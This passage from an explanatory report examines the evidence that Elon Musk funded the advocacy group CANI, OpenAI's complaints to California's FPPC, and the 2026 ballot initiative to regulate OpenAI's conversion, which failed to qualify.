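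The dismissal doesn't prove that CANI reported everything it should have. In its *No Action Closure Letter re FPPC No. 2025-00766; John Maceri* (2026), which closed an unrelated case, the FPPC cited "insufficient evidence to support a finding" of a violation. Such wording describes the evidence the agency had, so its weight depends on how thoroughly the staff investigated. A dismissal would support CANI much more strongly if the staff had reviewed its bank records than if they had relied only on what OpenAI submitted.

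The FPPC also did not have to decide whether Musk was a donor. A donor can legally give money to a group that lobbies against his competitor, and the group can often leave his name out of its lobbying reports. Whether Musk funded CANI therefore would not settle whether CANI broke the reporting rules.

### How strong was the evidence of a link to Musk?

O'Leary's first ground was that CANI and Musk made similar arguments. They did, but so did many people with no known connection to Musk. Anyone who read OpenAI's founding documents and knew some charity law could have concluded that the company was abandoning its purpose. OpenAI's lawyers made much the same complaint about EyesOnOpenAI two weeks after the letter to CANI became public. Distinctive phrases copied from Musk's court filings would be better evidence, but the passages Politico quoted from O'Leary's letter contain no examples.

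CANI's bill also seems partly at odds with Musk's interests, because the March version would have prohibited the sale of assets he had proposed to OpenAI's board a month earlier. He might still have welcomed a law that kept a competitor from raising money, especially after the board turned him down.

OpenAI's complaint about donor secrecy is harder to dismiss. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes O'Leary telling the San Francisco Standard that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them." She said OpenAI wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in its competitors. That is a fair question to ask a group that sponsors legislation, and CANI could have answered it by publishing a list of its donors.

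Secrecy alone does not point to Musk, though. Al-Sibai's *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's list of possible backers also included Zuckerberg and potentially Dustin Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar, two investors in its competitor Anthropic. An ordinary donor might also stay anonymous to avoid a dispute with OpenAI, and the subpoenas that summer gave such donors a good reason to do so.

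OpenAI's weakest ground for suspecting a connection with Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, was that Gardner lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, told the Standard that they had named the company after their street, which "used to be called Tesla Street," and that Musk knew nothing about it. Gizmodo attributes the explanation to Gardner and says he used to live on the street, but The Decoder quotes the owners directly, so its version is probably right. Either way, the name has an ordinary explanation, and Gardner's renting the house is not evidence of who funds his organization.

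The closest documented contact between Musk and a CANI donor is an appeal from Balaji's family, who asked him to look into the engineer's death. Musk has publicly questioned whether it was suicide. The appeal, which had nothing to do with CANI's money, shows that the family saw Musk as a possible ally, but not that he paid for the group or took part in its work.

Politico found no other definite sign of a link when it reported on the letter in May. Warren's denial also deserves some weight, because OpenAI was already in litigation with Musk and could have exposed a false statement by obtaining his records. But she said only that Musk did not fund the coalition. Without a full list of donors, outsiders cannot tell whether he gave through an intermediary or whether another OpenAI competitor contributed.

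## What did CANI try next, and how did the ballot initiative fare?

CANI's next campaign bypassed the legislature. On December 1, 2025, Poornima Ramarao, Suchir Balaji's mother, filed an initiative statute, a law that California voters can pass directly if enough of them first sign a petition. CANI sponsored the campaign, according to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*. Balaji's family was one of the two donors CANI had already named.

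CANI does not seem to have publicly appealed to Attorney General Rob Bonta or Governor Gavin Newsom in 2025, though it may have contacted them privately. The petition to Bonta described in the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* came from EyesOnOpenAI, a separate coalition.

AB 501 would have blocked OpenAI's restructuring before it happened. By December, Bonta had allowed it, so a new law could only undo the deal or regulate the resulting organizations. Ramarao tried each in turn with the ballot initiative.

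### From reversing the deal to regulating it

Ramarao rewrote the initiative on January 5, 2026. The new version, the *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act* (2026), is 52 pages long and differs from the first on almost every important point.

| | December 1 version, as Ballotpedia summarizes it | January 5 version |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations covered | Current or former nonprofits with a mission of research for the public good and more than $1 billion in assets | Research charities that converted or moved substantial assets to a for-profit, and the companies that received those assets |
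| Oversight board | Seven to nine members, most of them professors, former employees or people with proposals for the organizations | Seven members appointed by five elected state officials |
| Past conversions | The board could reverse them, including those since January 1, 2024 | The board could not reverse them, but the new rules would apply to organizations that had already converted |
| Independent directors | Not mentioned | At least three-quarters of the controlling nonprofit's board |
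| Expanding AI capabilities | Not mentioned | Board approval required first |

In late December ArcaMax reported that the measure aimed to reverse OpenAI's conversion, which was true of the first version. The January version would instead have given Bonta's October agreement the force of state law, with fines of up to $5 million per violation. OpenAI could have changed the agreement's terms only with the consent of the attorney general, the new board and a court. Judges could still have canceled transactions that broke the new rules.

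Ramarao's cover letter does not explain the change. The power to undo a deal that two states had already reviewed would have been easy to challenge in court. The new text reflects some concern about this, since it says the law would still apply to later conversions if a court refused to apply it to earlier ones.

The first version reserved three board seats for people who had written proposals on how the organizations should fulfill their missions, or for those people's representatives. CANI's supporters could have competed for those seats. It also set aside places for a Nobel laureate, two tenured professors and up to two former employees of the supervised organizations.

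Under the January version, the governor and attorney general would each have appointed two members, and the secretary of state, controller and treasurer one each. They would have chosen mainly from a public list of at least 30 candidates, drawn up by a committee of academics, leaders of technology safety groups and experts in nonprofit law. The new text barred anyone who had worked for a covered organization in the previous five years, including the recent OpenAI employees who had reserved seats under the earlier version. It also barred employees of significant competitors, which would have excluded the staff of Musk's xAI.

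The January text improved on AB 501's conversion ban by clearly covering OpenAI. Ramarao's definition of a conversion included any arrangement in which a nonprofit keeps control of a for-profit company.

But she also dropped the $1 billion minimum and did not say how large a transfer of "substantial assets" had to be to qualify. A private university that moved a valuable laboratory into a startup might have needed annual certification from the board. AB 501's March text had a similar problem with universities.

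### What OpenAI would have had to do

The rule on directors would have forced OpenAI to replace most of its nonprofit board. At least nine of the 11 directors would have had to be independent to meet the three-quarters requirement, but the *OpenAI Report Card* counted only two who were not also on the PBC's board. The other nine could not have qualified by resigning from the PBC, because nobody counted as independent until three years after leaving it.

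The text allowed one person to serve on both boards, but only if that person was an independent director. Its definition of an independent director excluded anyone on the for-profit's board, so no one could have used the exception.

Under Ramarao's text, the nonprofit would also have needed court approval to give up or weaken its control. That is stricter than the October agreement, which requires only notice, but looser than AB 501's outright ban.

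The most far-reaching rule concerned AI itself. OpenAI would have needed the board's approval before it "materially" expanded its capabilities. The board would have written the detailed definition, but it had to include:

- training systems significantly more capable than existing ones;
- releasing new capabilities, or offering systems to a much larger population;
- acquiring much more computing power or data;
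- developing new kinds of capability, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

The board would normally have had 90 days to decide. It would have had to approve an application from a company in good standing unless it found a problem, such as an unacceptable risk to "Safety and Security." The text defined that phrase to include economic displacement, environmental sustainability and concentrated power, so the board could have blocked a model that worked as intended. A company that went ahead without approval would have faced a fine of up to $10 million and the loss of any commercial benefit.

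This would have been a much stronger check than the October agreement, which relies on the nonprofit's own safety committee to halt a release. It would also have applied unevenly, because Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI did not begin as charities and could generally have trained equally powerful models without asking the board. That is hard to justify as safety policy, since a model's danger does not depend on whether its maker was once a nonprofit. The better argument for the rule is that OpenAI raised money and recruited staff by promising to benefit humanity, and its competitors did not take on the same charitable duty.

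Any California resident could have sued to enforce the law and kept 25% to 50% of the penalties, as could anyone who had donated to the original charity, including Musk. Bonta had refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf, and the initiative would have given him another way to sue, at least over violations of the new law. Since it would have given the same right to almost everyone else with an interest in OpenAI, the provision is poor evidence that he was involved in the initiative.

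The largest penalty was a "Charitable Asset Recapture Fee," which a company would owe if, for example, its nonprofit gave up control without a court's approval. The fee would have been at least the value of the shares the nonprofit received in the conversion, which for OpenAI was about $130 billion at the October 2025 price. But the text relied on companies agreeing to the fee in their deals with the attorney general. OpenAI had signed its deal ten weeks before Ramarao filed the amended text, so it would have had good grounds to contest the fee.

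### What it would have cost the state

In *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026), the Legislative Analyst's Office, California's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, expected the initiative to cost the state between millions and tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly as much as the low hundreds of millions. Fees and penalties would generally have covered this, but taxpayers might first have had to provide up to tens of millions to set up the board.

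The range is wide because nobody knew how many organizations the law would cover or how often people would sue. The Legislative Analyst's Office was also unsure whether the state and federal constitutions would allow every provision, but assumed in its estimate that they would. It added that tax revenue could change if the new rules caused technology companies to earn less or employ fewer people in California.

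### Alexander Oldham and OpenAI's second complaint

Alexander Oldham of Point Richmond filed two AI initiatives on the same day as Ramarao. One would have set up a commission to license AI companies and require them to plan for displaced workers and for human control of AI systems, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*.

The other initiative would have regulated AI companies incorporated as nonprofits or public benefit corporations "under California law," according to the official summary in Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*. That wording might not have covered OpenAI, because its nonprofit and its public benefit corporation are both incorporated in Delaware.

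In February 2026, OpenAI filed another complaint with the FPPC, which had dismissed its first a few months earlier. OpenAI asked the agency to investigate Oldham's connections, raised the possibility that he was tied to CANI, and accused CANI of failing to report contributions.

According to SFist, OpenAI pointed to Oldham's connections to Anthropic, where his stepsister is a senior employee, and to Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur who lost a trademark case against OpenAI. Oldham's mother is a friend of Ravine and has invested with him.

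Oldham did not dispute that he knew these people, but he denied that they had anything to do with his proposals. He told Politico he and his stepsister had not been close since his stepfather died 20 years earlier, and that he had met Ravine a few times about a decade earlier. He said he had written the measures himself, using chatbots for help with the legal details, and had never heard of CANI. Anthropic said it opposed the measures and had no association with them. It also objected to "what appears to be a personal attack on one of our employees."

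The shared filing date and some of the contents gave OpenAI a reason to ask about CANI, but they don't show that Oldham and CANI worked together. Oldham's measures and Ramarao's January text all required official approval before a company expanded its AI capabilities. But Ballotpedia's account of her December text mentions no such rule, and by January anyone could read Oldham's proposals and borrow from them. The official summaries of the two sets of measures also share phrases, such as "seven appointed members with specified expertise," because the attorney general's office wrote them.

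Oldham withdrew both measures on February 24, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI." The pressure SFist describes was OpenAI's inquiries into his background and its complaint to the regulator. Both are legal, but they can frighten someone who had worked in his family's small boat-chartering business and had no campaign experience. He said he had wanted to draw attention to the issue and never planned a serious campaign.

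The accusation about CANI's contributions did not depend on Oldham. Ramarao's filing lists two lawyers at Rutan & Tucker as her contacts, and they either were paid or worked for free. Californians who support a ballot measure may have to report either kind of help. But that duty generally begins only when supporters start circulating a petition. Ramarao could not do that until February 4, so OpenAI may have complained before any report was due. The FPPC does not appear to have announced a decision by December 2026.

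### The petition

On February 4, 2026, the state cleared Ramarao to collect signatures. She had 180 days, until August 3, to gather 546,651 valid ones, equal to 5% of the votes cast for governor in 2022, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026).

To qualify for the November 2026 ballot, Ramarao had to submit her petitions well before the August deadline. Officials had to finish verifying signatures by June 25, and they advised campaigns to submit petitions by April 17 to leave time for checking a random sample. That gave her about ten weeks to collect roughly 7,600 valid signatures a day. On June 25, the California Secretary of State (2026) announced the 14 measures that had qualified for November, while hers was still circulating. If she had met the August deadline, the initiative would have had to wait for the 2028 general election.

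On August 14, an elections analyst notified the counties that the petition had failed because supporters had filed fewer signatures than the law required (Hackeling, 2026, *Initiative*). The notice doesn't include the number filed, so it is unclear whether supporters came close or filed none. The petition failed on the raw count, before officials checked whether the signatures were valid.

The signature total was probably low. Campaigns must notify the state when they collect a quarter of the required signatures, which was about 137,000 for Ramarao's initiative. The California Secretary of State's list of failed measures records this notice for an initiative about attorneys' contracts but not for hers.

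The campaign seems to have had little money. California initiative campaigns usually rely on paid signature gatherers, and in 2024 they spent an average of $15.08 per required signature. At that rate, Ramarao's petition would have cost about $8.2 million. Her initiative does not appear in the FPPC's *November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot*, which lists the largest donors to committees that had raised at least $1 million for measures still in circulation or awaiting verification. A committee below that threshold may have reported some money for it. The list shows $10 million from OpenAI for its own chatbot safety measure, which also failed to qualify.

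CANI's campaign had asked for help in an open letter on its website, addressed to Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and other "Well Endowed Individuals In a Position to Act." The letter shows that the campaign would have welcomed Musk's money. Publishing it would have been strange if he was already funding the group, although a secret donor might have wanted it as cover. The failure of the petition, CANI's most ambitious project, is stronger evidence that Musk was not a hidden backer, because he could easily have paid the few million dollars needed to gather the signatures.
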